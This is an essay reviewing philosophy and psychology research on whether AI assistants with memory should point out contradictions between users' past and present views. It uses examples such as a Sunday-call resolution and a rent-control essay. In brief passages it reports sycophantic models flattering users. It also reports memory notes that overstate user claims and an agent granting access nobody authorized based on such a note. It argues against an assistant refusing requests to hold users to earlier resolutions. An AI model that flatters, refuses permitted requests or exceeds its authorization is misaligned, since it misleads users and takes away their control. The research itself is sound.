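To separate the cases, Lang borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two kinds of conflict. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and an orchestral concert. This conflict is *extrinsic*, because it arises only from a lack of time, and nothing about loving mountains counts against loving Beethoven. In an *intrinsic* conflict, the person is divided between two ways of seeing what matters. In an aspiring vegetarian's considered view, the pleasure of eating meat is irrelevant, not merely outweighed. Yet she still feels its pull, and from the other point of view it is a perfectly good reason to eat meat.

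On Callard's account, a weak-willed person has two conflicting perspectives and endorses the dominant one, but acts on reasons that belong to the subordinate one. They can't settle the conflict by deliberating, because taking up either perspective shuts out the other. An *aspirant* tries to grow out of such a conflict by acquiring a value they don't yet fully grasp. For example, someone who finds classical music dull might keep listening in order to learn to love it. Aspirants act for reasons they will properly understand only later.

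Lang concludes that an adviser should support the user's dominant perspective by default but allow challenges to it, because the subordinate perspective may be the beginning of a better set of values. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he helps him anyway and feels guilty. An assistant that held Huck to his stated principles would have discouraged him from helping Jim.

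Example B shows a difficulty with this scheme. Lang says an adviser can rule out weakness of will when the conflict is extrinsic. Wanting a free Sunday and wanting to please a client are compatible in general and clash only because of the calendar, so the conflict looks extrinsic. But for Holton, a user who breaks the resolution because the client is hard to refuse is a textbook case of weakness of will. Lang could reply that the conflict becomes intrinsic if the user made the rule in order to stop caring about clients' wishes at weekends. That seems right, but then the diagnosis depends on why the user made the resolution, which a stored line such as "no work calls on Sundays" doesn't include.

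### Co-reasoning and its burden of proof

Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, a continuing discussion in which adviser and user both give reasons. The adviser contributes comparisons of the user's behaviour over time, and the user contributes introspection and knowledge of events in their life. Lang wants a middle course between flattering the user and taking over the decision. The adviser should expect the user to still hold their earlier values unless something has changed. If the user seems inconsistent, each side should be able to justify what it asserts. The user's burden of proof is greater if the change is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated.

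The adviser might ask the wavering utilitarian whether they used to believe the theory, how they felt when it suggested giving money away, and whether other values had once seemed too demanding until they managed to live up to them. Discomfort or a sense of having betrayed their integrity would be some evidence of weakness of will. A feeling that the old value now belongs to somebody else would suggest real change. The user may turn out to believe only that people must prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice. If neither the adviser nor the user can settle the matter, the adviser should leave its models as they are until it learns more. It must not veto what the user does.

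One objection is that such an adviser would help people with repugnant aims, such as a committed eugenicist, to pursue them better. Lang replies that developers could exclude extreme values, and that people who examine themselves closely should tend to lose bad values. The second reply is optimistic, since a fanatic can examine himself closely and remain a fanatic. Another objection is that an adviser centred on the user's own values would make people self-absorbed. Lang replies that this depends on the values, and that someone who aspires to be a more attentive father should end up spending more time with his family. He accepts that the advice shows only what users would tell themselves if they were more like the people they wish to be, and doesn't establish what is morally right.

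The most relevant objection is interference. People tend to give machines too much authority, and a user who hears that they are "really" a vegetarian may believe it and act on it. Lang answers that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that friends and advertisers already influence everyone. He recommends that advisers by default use only text and make only factual claims, in the least biasing words available, and that users who want a pushier adviser be able to choose one. That default would suit a general assistant too, but existing pressure from advertisers is a poor argument for adding more.

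### Is it disrespectful to ask people to justify a change?

Lang anticipates part of this complaint in a footnote, where he says that users need to defend only the claim that their values have changed, not the new values themselves. A former vegetarian has to give the adviser some reason to accept that they are no longer a vegetarian, but doesn't have to prove that eating meat is right. Friends often ask for this sort of explanation, and "What changed?" can be a sign of interest.

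It is hard to say what explanation would meet the burden of proof. Lang says that deliberation cannot resolve intrinsic conflicts, so people must simply decide. He also admits that someone may be unable to find out by introspection why they value something different today. If so, "I've decided" is sometimes all a sincere user can truthfully say, but a user who is making excuses can say it too. If the adviser accepts that answer, the burden of proof does little to catch weakness of will, but demanding more penalizes honest people who are bad at explaining themselves.

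The abruptness test also casts doubt on some of the most important changes people make. People lose their faith, leave marriages or give up careers after a single conversation or a death in the family, and may be unable to explain why until years later. Users are also asked to justify a value only when they change it, never when they keep it out of inertia, which favours whatever they happened to tell the software first.

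These objections don't seem decisive for a coach that someone has chosen for this purpose. That person has agreed to awkward questions and can answer "I don't know". A general assistant has no such agreement. It can ask what it needs to know to do the job ("Is this for the web shop?"), but once the user says they have changed their mind, it should take their word for it and correct the record. Leaving the record unchanged until the user gives a better explanation would not stop them from changing their mind, but the assistant would keep giving advice based on views they say they no longer hold.

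### Can merely giving information be paternalistic?

*Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice, or presuming to manage it, for that person's own good. The usual distinction between soft and hard paternalism owes most to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. *Soft* paternalism means interfering only when a choice is not really voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed, or just long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. *Hard* paternalism means overriding choices that are voluntary and informed. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there's no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, stopping him would be hard paternalism.

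By this standard, pointing out the database mix-up is barely paternalistic, since it gives a misinformed person a fact and leaves the choice to them. Refusing to schedule the Sunday call would be hard paternalism if the user remembers the resolution and wants the call. A single reminder falls between the two, and its defenders will say it doesn't interfere with the user's choice, since the user can read it and still book the call.

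But the definition also covers presuming to manage someone's choice, which a person can do while saying only true things. A colleague who mentions the calories each time someone takes a biscuit can be right every time and still grate, because the colleague assumes a say in what others eat and doesn't trust them to decide for themselves. A developer can check an assistant for the same assumption by reversing the examples. Suppose a user had resolved to work more weekends and now asks for help booking a family holiday. If the assistant reminds people of resolutions to rest but not of resolutions to work, it is steering them towards a life its developer approves of.

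The user may have forgotten their earlier position the first time an assistant reminds them of it. They almost certainly haven't forgotten it a week later, so if a second reminder changes what they do, it must be through guilt, annoyance or embarrassment. Tone matters for the same reason. "You'd set Sundays aside, so would Monday work?" leaves the decision to the user, whereas "I thought your Sundays mattered to you" invites them to justify themselves.

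Silence can also be paternalistic. If an assistant leaves out a past decision because the reminder might make the user feel bad, it is managing them for their own good without their knowledge. The objection to paternalism therefore counts against any remark or omission that rests on a low opinion of the user's ability to run their own life, and it doesn't support saying as little as possible.

### One side has the transcripts

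Two friends who disagree about what one of them said last spring are roughly equal because both have forgotten most of it, but an assistant may have the text. Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, a commentary on Lang, argues that co-reasoning overlooks this kind of power imbalance. He imagines an adviser telling a user that they felt differently "on these 132 prior occasions" and that today's denial is an outlier. The adviser might be wrong, but the user will find its claim hard to resist.

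Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. A user should take a pattern seriously if thirty close friends and relatives pointed it out, or if it appeared in the user's own detailed journal. Lang is right about evidence that is reliable and relevant, but the assistant's 132 entries may be neither. Thirty friends are different observers, whereas the entries may all come from a single system that classified the user as a vegetarian early on and interpreted later remarks in that light. A journal also differs because its author can read all of it, including the pages that don't fit the pattern.

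Relevance is the bigger problem, because a long history of vegetarianism shows that someone used to be a vegetarian, which they may not dispute. The same 132 entries could belong to someone who has given it up for good or to someone who is slipping tonight. The history may make a slip somewhat more likely, since people rarely abandon long-standing values, but it can't outweigh a user's clear statement that they have done so.

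The assistant also chooses what to quote. Suppose the user resolved in March to keep Sundays free, and remarked in May that a quick call on Sunday evening made Monday much easier. Either quotation would be accurate, but each alone would push the decision in a different direction. Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* makes the general point that AI systems with memory "select, organise and reflect back" what people have told them, and so can shape how people understand themselves. Most people also like to appear consistent, so a well-chosen quotation can be used to influence them. An assistant that cites a past position should therefore include any later remark that qualifies it, and let the user see the original.

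Queloz also worries that personalized advice turns injustices into private problems of self-improvement. In the case of the Sunday call, if the employer expects staff to answer clients at weekends, reminding the user of the resolution treats the employer's demand as a failure of the user's willpower. Lang replies that this depends on the user's values, and that a politically minded user would have a politically minded adviser. But an assistant with a note about the resolution and none about the employer will tend to look for the problem in the user.

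### When the user asks to be held to it

Most of these objections weaken if the user said in March, "Hold me to this." The reminder then carries out the user's own instruction.

The classic model is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any request to be freed. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He treats binding oneself as setting up something in the outside world that makes a later decision more likely, which excludes a private resolution. Asking an assistant to intervene could qualify, but it would be a weak constraint because the user can always open the calendar and book the call without the assistant.

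Parfit's discussion of promises suggests when a user can withdraw such a request. He considers someone who makes a friend promise never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. Begging doesn't release the friend, because addiction clouds judgement, and Parfit says the same could be true under extreme stress or an extraordinary temptation like that of the Sirens. When nothing clouds a person's judgement, most of us believe they can always release others from such a promise, whatever its wording. A general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to disregard any later order can still call it off. By that standard, a user who answers the reminder with "I know, book it anyway" has released the assistant, even if a client persuaded them, because a client's persuasion isn't that kind of temptation.

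Parfit describes one case in which a husband seems unable to release his wife from a promise. A young Russian socialist, who will inherit large estates in several years, signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she could plausibly feel bound to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so can't release her.

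Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that this argument undermines itself. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land, because on Parfit's principles a promise binds only the self who makes it. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so it isn't clear that she is still bound. An assistant that refused to book the call out of loyalty to the user's March self would have a weaker case than she does, because it has no marriage to appeal to and its developer may have replaced the underlying model since then.

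Lang argues that a user can't coherently use personalization to put themselves under a dictatorial assistant that disregards their own perspective, and he compares his argument to Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery. The Prindle Institute's *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* argues that even in ordinary errands, a tool that keeps following an instruction after the user withdraws it turns consent into a lasting grant of power.

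A user who says "Hold me to this" therefore allows the assistant to remind them more often, but not to refuse their requests. The assistant may mention the resolution even though the user surely remembers it, and may do so again on the third Sunday, when a reminder would be nagging if the user hadn't asked for it. If the user asked for a delay, the assistant may also wait until the next morning before sending an invitation. The permission covers only what the user named, so a request about Sunday calls doesn't extend to Sunday emails, let alone to diet or spending. It would help to agree in March on exceptions, an end date and how the user can cancel the arrangement. A user who wants protection from a hasty change of mind could specify that cancelling takes effect only after a night's sleep, and could still book the call themselves in the meantime.

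## How people react when shown their own inconsistency

A user who says "Hold me to this" assumes that a reminder will help. Psychologists have studied for decades how people react when they act against their own views or are prompted to think about having done so. Most of that research used students and questionnaires, and one of its best-known results has recently failed to hold up. The research still gives a rough idea of how users might react when an assistant points out a contradiction. Some may explain it away, and others may come to believe an incorrect record of what they said before.

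### Dissonance and the tuition-fee essays

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people are supposed to feel when two of their thoughts conflict, or when they act against something they believe. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that this discomfort pushes people to remove the conflict. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) gives the example of someone who eats pork chops at a family dinner while strongly disapproving of the meat industry. The diner can stop eating, but can also decide that the industry isn't so bad, dwell on how much the family enjoys the meal, or conclude that one chop makes no difference. Festinger was vague about when people would choose one response over another. A developer who wants flagged contradictions to bring users back to their earlier plans is relying on them to change their behavior rather than justify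 it.

Researchers usually test the theory by having people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinion further towards the essay. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries to test this prediction. They fixed their main analyses in advance.

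Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. The experimenter told one group to write arguments for the rise. A second group wrote similar arguments, but the experimenter first told them that it was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form. A third group was also free to refuse, but suggested other topics for the university to look into. Everyone had five minutes, then rated how far they agreed with the rise, from 1 to 9. Most had answered the same question in a survey at least a week before.

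| Average rating | Argued for the rise, free to refuse | Argued for the rise, simply instructed | Wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the essay (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Agreement after the essay (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Being free to refuse to write the essay made no difference to students' later views (d = −0.03, where d is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations). Students who argued for the rise did end up somewhat more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), but they still firmly opposed it, averaging 2.6 out of 9.

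The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues modelled theirs on had ten students in each group and reported an effect of d = 2.40. Such small groups were normal. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), by the replication team, lists about a hundred earlier experiments of this type. Only four averaged more than 40 people per condition, and none was preregistered.

Some critics of the replication point out that the students who were simply instructed to write still rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies counted as support for the theory even though the equivalent groups gave higher ratings. They add that they tested one procedure and did not set out to refute dissonance theory as a whole. That is fair, since students who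 argued against their own view did report more conflict and discomfort than the others. But among the students who were free to refuse, those who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the fee rise afterwards. If discomfort drove the change of opinion, one would expect the reverse, though perhaps the strongest opponents simply felt the most conflict and moved the least. A simpler explanation for the change is that spending five minutes thinking up good arguments for higher fees makes higher fees look slightly better.

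Nobody in these experiments told the students what they had said in the earlier survey, so the study measures the effect of acting inconsistently and offers little evidence about the effect of hearing about it from an assistant. It does suggest that people often notice the conflict on their own. A user who books a Sunday call may already feel uneasy about it, and the assistant's reminder would then add nothing new.

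The closest match is example C, the rent-control essay. The replication gives little support for mentioning the user's old view as a safeguard against the essay changing their mind unnoticed. The students' views shifted by less than half a point on a nine-point scale compared with the neutral essay, and the students had to produce the arguments themselves. Someone who asks an assistant for eight hundred words and skims the result does much less of the thinking that seems to have shifted the students' views.

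### Getting people to recall their own failures

A different procedure, *hypocrisy induction*, more closely resembles an assistant pointing out a contradiction. People first endorse a norm and then recall times they broke it. Researchers have used this procedure to encourage recycling, condom use and donations, among other things.

*When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypocrisy effect on discrimination with 80 white students in France. Three of the four groups saw charts, supposedly from a survey at their own university. One group's charts showed that most students did not discriminate against French people of foreign origin, another's showed that most disapproved of doing so, and the third's showed both. These students then filled in a questionnaire about times when they had criticized, avoided,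 kept their distance from, stared at or been wary of a foreign person, with details of when, where and whom. The control group did neither. The researchers then asked everyone how long they would be willing to spend handing out flyers for an anti-discrimination association, and took their names and email addresses.

The control group offered 10.5 minutes on average. Students who had seen one kind of chart offered 25 to 30 minutes, and those who had seen both offered 45. The students also played an online ball game against three invented players, one black and two white. Those who had seen both charts threw to the black player sooner than the control group did, but the share of throws to that player barely rose, from 29.8% to 32.4%, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Since the control group saw no charts either, the study can't separate the effect of recalling failures from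 that of learning what other students think. The researchers dropped six people who recalled no failures at all, and those people might have reacted differently.

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 29 published and nine unpublished studies. Hypocrisy induction increased both people's intentions to follow the norm and how much they actually followed it. For intentions, the pooled correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.46) across 19 comparisons and 1,127 people. With two groups of equal size, that is a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be impressive for a short exercise.

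Priolo and colleagues also found signs that recalling the failures can be enough by itself. This matters because an assistant that flags a contradiction usually skips the first step. Hardly any assistant would ask a user to write a paragraph on the value of rest before mentioning the Sunday rule. However, the full procedure works better when its first step makes the standard vivid, so a reminder alone is probably weaker.

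The pooled figure may be too high. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, and small studies reach print mainly when chance has made their effects look large. Including nine unpublished studies helps but can't remove the problem. In *Vicarious Dissonance*, Jaubert, Fillon and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in studies of people who watch somebody else act inconsistently. Their average effect was 0.41 standard deviations. One correction for selective publication cut it to about 0.2, while others gave estimates from roughly zero to 0.64. The average study had less than a 39% chance of detecting the effect even if it was real. These figures are about observers, so they can't be used to work out how much to lower the estimate from Priolo and colleagues. But about half of the effects came from versions of hypocrisy induction, and the samples were mostly students, as they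 usually are in this field.

Even if the full estimate is right, it applies only partly to assistants. Participants in these studies search their own memories instead of being shown a record. They also recall breaking norms that almost everyone around them accepts, such as protecting the environment. A rule about Sunday calls is private, and a user can drop it without feeling like a hypocrite. The mechanism hardly applies in example A. The user who asks for MongoDB code in a PostgreSQL project has made a mistake, and a flag helps by giving them a fact, so they don't need to feel guilty.

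Guilt might have some use after a real lapse. Ferguson (2024) pooled experiments on how one moral or immoral act affects the next, and found that people who had behaved badly tended to compensate by behaving better afterwards (an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations). A user who feels bad about taking a work call one Sunday might therefore try harder to avoid work the next. This is speculative, though, because few people would regard a work call as immoral.

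### Explaining the departure away

People can also deal with a reminder by finding reasons why it doesn't matter. Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022), in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, ran an online experiment with 222 people. Everyone read a text about carbon emissions that stressed each person's responsibility to cut them. One group then rated how often in the past month they had failed to do six things that help the environment. A second group rated how often they had done them. The control group went straight to the final questions. The first group and the control group differed only in whether they had gone through their own failures, so comparing them comes unusually close to isolating the effect of the reminder.

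Going through their failures made people feel worse. They scored 2.66 on a five-point scale of negative feelings such as embarrassment, compared with 1.93 in the control group. It did not strengthen their intention to change, which averaged 5.39 out of 7 in both groups. They also agreed more than the control group with statements that changing their lifestyle was unnecessary (2.62 compared with 1.94 out of 7).

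So the reminder hurt, and it seems to have prompted some people to argue that they had nothing to fix. But an average of 2.62 means that most people still rejected those statements, and intentions were already high enough to leave limited room for improvement. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the reminder, which might affect what people do later. Still, the sample was large enough to give the study a good chance of detecting an effect much smaller than the one Priolo and colleagues reported, and the study found none.

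The people who recalled their good behaviour agreed more than the other groups that they had already done enough. Their intentions were also lower, at 4.91, although that difference was not statistically significant. An assistant that congratulates a user on keeping eleven Sundays in a row free may give them an excuse not to keep the twelfth free. The evidence for this is thin, but it is a reason not to assume that a friendly reminder is harmless.

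Arguing that change is unnecessary is only one way people respond to their own inconsistency. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues collect several others from the literature. People deny responsibility ("the client insisted"), play down the act ("it's only half an hour"), look for support for their original attitude, or forget the episode. Some researchers think people use one response at a time, whichever is most readily available. Others think the choice depends on importance, with people forgetting trivial conflicts, changing their attitude over moderately important ones, and reaffirming their original view when the matter is very important to them.

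If the last idea is right, pointing out contradictions that involve someone's deepest values would mostly lead them to state those values more firmly, and might not change their behaviour. The same review mentions a suggestion that people justify themselves more when friends or family are present, because backing down would be embarrassing. It is unclear whether an assistant would have the same effect. A user can close the chat without embarrassment, but may know that the assistant keeps a record.

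These escape routes also make it hard to tell from the user's reply whether a reminder helped. A user who says "Sundays aren't that important to me any more" might have changed their mind in May, or two seconds after reading the reminder. In the second case, the assistant has helped weaken a resolution it meant to protect. If it then records that the user no longer cares about Sundays, it will treat the excuse as the user's past position in later conversations.

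### How unpleasant is it?

Bran and Vaidis (2020), in *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, asked 102 French students to write in favour of protecting the environment. Half then recalled things they had done in the past month that harmed it, and the other half recalled things that helped. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much pleasure, arousal or control they felt. Bosone and colleagues did find a clear difference in mood, perhaps because they had more participants and asked about specific feelings such as embarrassment, while Bran and Vaidis asked about general mood. Priolo and colleagues call the evidence on discomfort inconclusive because too few studies measured it.

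Within the group that recalled harmful behaviour, however, people who recalled more instances felt less pleasure. This is only a correlation, and people with more to confess may differ in other ways. But it fits the common-sense view that longer reminders hurt more. One mention of the Sunday rule is unlikely to upset anybody much, whereas a list of every Sunday the user has worked since March might. Queloz's imagined adviser confronts a user with 132 earlier occasions, which would be among the more painful reminders.

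An assistant's remark could be less unpleasant than these exercises because it is shorter and often concerns something trivial. It could also be more unpleasant because it can arrive unasked in the middle of a task, whereas the participants had agreed to take part in a study and chose which failures to remember.

### People misremember what they used to think

People often don't know what their earlier position was, although everything so far assumes that they do. In a classic study published in 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several issues, including the busing of pupils to integrate schools. Days later the students discussed busing in small groups, each with a well-prepared ally of the experimenters who argued against the group's view. Many students changed their minds. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original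 answers and said they would check, but the students remembered answers close to their new opinions.

Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found much the same in 2018 when students read about an issue instead of discussing it. The students gave their views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and later read a text that argued for one side. Those who had disagreed with that side tended to move towards it. They also tended to remember their original views as closer to that side than they had been, so they underestimated how much they had changed.

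This is a problem for Lang's test, which treats an honest user's "I have never thought that" as a sign that the adviser's model is wrong. The students in both experiments were presumably honest, but many of them would have said the same about views they held before changing their minds. If the user in example C came to support rent control after reading new studies, they may sincerely deny ever having opposed it and think an accurate quotation from last year is mistaken or even made up.

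A flag could have a benefit other than consistency. Someone who discovers that they used to hold the opposite view learns that they can be persuaded, and may become more patient with people who still hold it. But the experiments tested memory for attitudes after a deliberate attempt at persuasion, so they are weaker evidence about concrete decisions. People may forget that they chose PostgreSQL, but they have less reason to rewrite the memory, and the project's files will show the choice anyway.

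### What a wrong record can do

People who can't reliably remember their positions may also accept positions that were never theirs. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a card trick. They showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph. In some rounds they secretly handed over the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

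Choosing between faces is a matter of taste and has little consequence, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the trick with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard that asked how far they agreed with various statements. A hidden patch of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left their ratings in place. When the researchers asked people to read out and discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed positions, and many argued for it.

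The most worrying result for anyone building an assistant with a memory is that a false record of people's opinions can change those opinions. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered some of people's answers on political issues to show the opposite position. In the first experiment, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When the researchers asked for their views again, later in the session and a week afterwards, participants' opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those whom the researchers had also asked to give arguments for the position.

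Suppose the user in example C had summarized someone else's case against rent control for a class, and the assistant had stored it as the user's own opinion. Months later the assistant says, "You've argued before that rent control discourages building. What changed?" The user doesn't remember the conversation, assumes the record is right, and makes up a plausible account of how they came to hold that view. These experiments suggest that this account could shift their present opinion towards a view they never held.

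Some differences make users less likely than the participants in the experiments to accept a false account of their past positions, and others make them more likely. Participants had no reason to doubt their own answer sheets, whereas many users know that assistants make mistakes. Users can also check the original conversation if the assistant links to it. On the other hand, participants failed to notice changes to answers they had given minutes earlier, and an assistant may refer to something the user said last year. Language models also write fluently and rarely sound unsure, which can make their mistakes more convincing.

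A user's agreement is therefore poor evidence that the record is accurate. A person may say "Yes, I suppose I did say that" because they remember, or because they trust the machine more than their own memory. Asking "What changed?" is riskier than it sounds, because it invites the kind of explanation that made the false positions stick. Lang's co-reasoning, in which the user has to justify a change of values, relies heavily on such questions. Relying on them would be a mistake until the adviser has established that the user held the earlier position.

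### Confronting people or letting them say it

Counsellors who treat heavy drinkers often have clients who say that their family matters most to them and then spend the evening in a bar. Counsellors once commonly confronted such clients, pointing out the inconsistency and pressing them to admit it. In *motivational interviewing*, which the psychologist William Miller developed in the 1980s, the counsellor instead asks open questions and reflects back what the client says, so that clients describe for themselves the gap between what they want and what they do. If a client argues, the counsellor doesn't argue back.

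In 1993, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with a client-centred counsellor, or a waiting list. Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks, and the two styles did not differ significantly in their overall effect on it. But the confrontational style provoked more resistance, such as arguing and interrupting. Clients who resisted more did worse a year later, and the more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking by then (a correlation of 0.65).

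This falls short of proving that confrontation backfires, though it is often cited as proof. Each group had only about 14 people, and the correlation could also run the other way, since counsellors may have confronted the clients who were least willing to change. A 2010 review by Brad Lundahl and colleagues covered 119 studies of motivational interviewing, the gentle method. It found a small benefit compared with no treatment or a weak alternative (0.28 standard deviations) and no reliable advantage over other specific treatments (0.09).

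A full counselling session would be excessive for a calendar entry, but an assistant can borrow one part of counselling by letting the user raise the conflict. In example B, if the assistant says "You said you wouldn't take calls on Sundays", the user's natural response is to defend the call. If it asks "Does Sunday suit you?", the user can bring up the rule if it still matters. This doesn't work for someone who has forgotten the decision. Asking the web-shop owner "Does MongoDB suit you?" would be useless, because the owner needs to be told about PostgreSQL.

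Questions also influence people, but only slightly. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 104,096 people, found that just asking people about a health behaviour shifted it by 0.06 standard deviations. If half of all users would have kept their Sunday free anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 52%. Many of the studies had a considerable risk of bias, but the estimate hardly changed among the better ones. A question from an assistant at the moment of decision might have more effect than a questionnaire about exercise. Still, a neutral question is a fairly safe choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid influencing users.

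### Consistency as a sales technique

People like to act in line with what they have already said or done, as salespeople and fundraisers have long known. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Fewer than one in five agreed, compared with about three quarters of householders who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. This *foot-in-the-door* technique has fairly good evidence behind it. Ferguson found that, in studies of this kind, people who had already done one good deed were 0.44 standard deviations more willing to do another.

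The small sign resembles a past position, and an assistant may have stored hundreds of a user's past positions. "You told me in January that this was the year you'd take your health seriously" could open a reminder about a missed run or an advertisement for a gym. The technique seems to depend on people's wish to see themselves as consistent, and it can work without any argument that the second request is a good idea. A user might likewise keep the Sunday rule because they dislike looking inconsistent, even if the rule has stopped making sense.

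Not everyone cares strongly about being consistent. In 1995, Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire that measures *preference for consistency*, with statements about how important it is to act predictably and to appear consistent to others. At least half of their participants had no strong preference. Low scorers tended not to show the textbook consistency effects, including foot-in-the-door and dissonance.

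The same flag could therefore affect two people very differently. One feels caught out and cancels the call, whether or not they want to. The other asks why it matters what they said in March. Even a mild remark may put more pressure on the first user than the developer intended, while the second is likely to act on a flag only if it gives a reason, such as the orders table being in another database. An assistant usually doesn't know which kind of user it has, but a reminder that gives the reason as well as the old position would serve both.

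### When the challenge comes from an AI system

None of the experiments above involved an assistant telling a user that they had contradicted something they said in an earlier conversation. Two other well-known experiments, on AI systems that challenge people or decline to, come closer but didn't involve this either.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the first in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Evidently people will let a machine challenge a view that matters to them, and some will change it. But the model used facts that addressed each person's reasons, and it didn't accuse anyone of inconsistency. Participants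 had also given their reasons only minutes earlier, so they didn't have to trust the model's account of what they had once said. The result therefore gives more support for telling the user in example C about new evidence on rent control than for telling them what they used to think.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people consider personal conflicts. Some discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Some participants got responses that affirmed their behaviour, and others got less flattering ones. Those who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

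Users may well be grateful for a reminder about a database, which is a much milder challenge than a suggestion that they have treated a friend badly. For the Sunday call, the study is a reason to be cautious about using gratitude to judge whether a reminder helped. A user who wanted to hear "Booked!" may rate an assistant lower for mentioning the rule, even when they needed the reminder.

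## Checking that the contradiction is real

The choice-blindness experiments found that a false record can shift what people believe, so an assistant should check an apparent contradiction before mentioning it. Suppose the assistant's memory of the user in example C contains the line "Opposes rent control because it discourages building", and the user now asks for an essay in favour of rent control. The assistant should find what the user originally wrote, and check whether the words were the user's own and when they were written. It should also compare the conditions attached to the old and new statements, look for changes since then, and consider whether the essay expresses the user's opinion. Memory systems make mistakes at each of these steps.

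### Finding the original words

Suppose the note comes from a conversation in February, in which the user wrote: "I'm leaning against strict rent caps in a city this short of housing, because they put builders off." The note leaves out "leaning", "strict" and the housing shortage, so a tentative opinion about one policy in one city is recorded as opposition to rent control in general.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI assistants' notes present a claim more firmly than the user did. The researchers ran 1,600 scenarios with sixteen language models in two open-source personal assistant programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each scenario, a simulated user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat, and the assistant could save notes. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant saved the claim with more authority than the user had given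 it, as a stable preference, a fact or a standing procedure. In 25%, the note didn't mention that the claim came from the user. OpenClaw saved one passing opinion as part of the user's background and philosophy, while Hermes-Agent kept a one-line note of the same opinion.

Mao and colleagues designed these scenarios to provoke the problem, so ordinary use of ChatGPT or Claude may produce fewer such notes. Newer models also did much better overall. With Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 relied on the user's claim in 71% of follow-up chats, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 15%. But the newest models still relied on the claim much more often when they had saved it (41% of runs) than when they hadn't (17%).

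The missing hedge matters because a model that reads the note later has no other record of what the user said. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a memory tool that turned a casual, uncertain remark about a colleague's security clearance into a confident, dated statement. An agent then relied on that statement to grant access that nobody had authorized. When the note included the words "a user thinks", the agent no longer granted access.

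A developer can avoid much of this by storing the user's sentence beside the summary. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared giving models notes that had lost the source of a conclusion with giving them no notes. The notes never helped, and they made four of the eight models do worse, because those models gave a confident wrong answer where they would otherwise have declined to answer. In tests on tool-use tasks, models working from such notes recovered the right action at most 14% of the time, compared with 60 to 100% when the notes put the source first. However, this fix fails without warning once the source no longer fits in the available space, unless the note also records whether it is complete.

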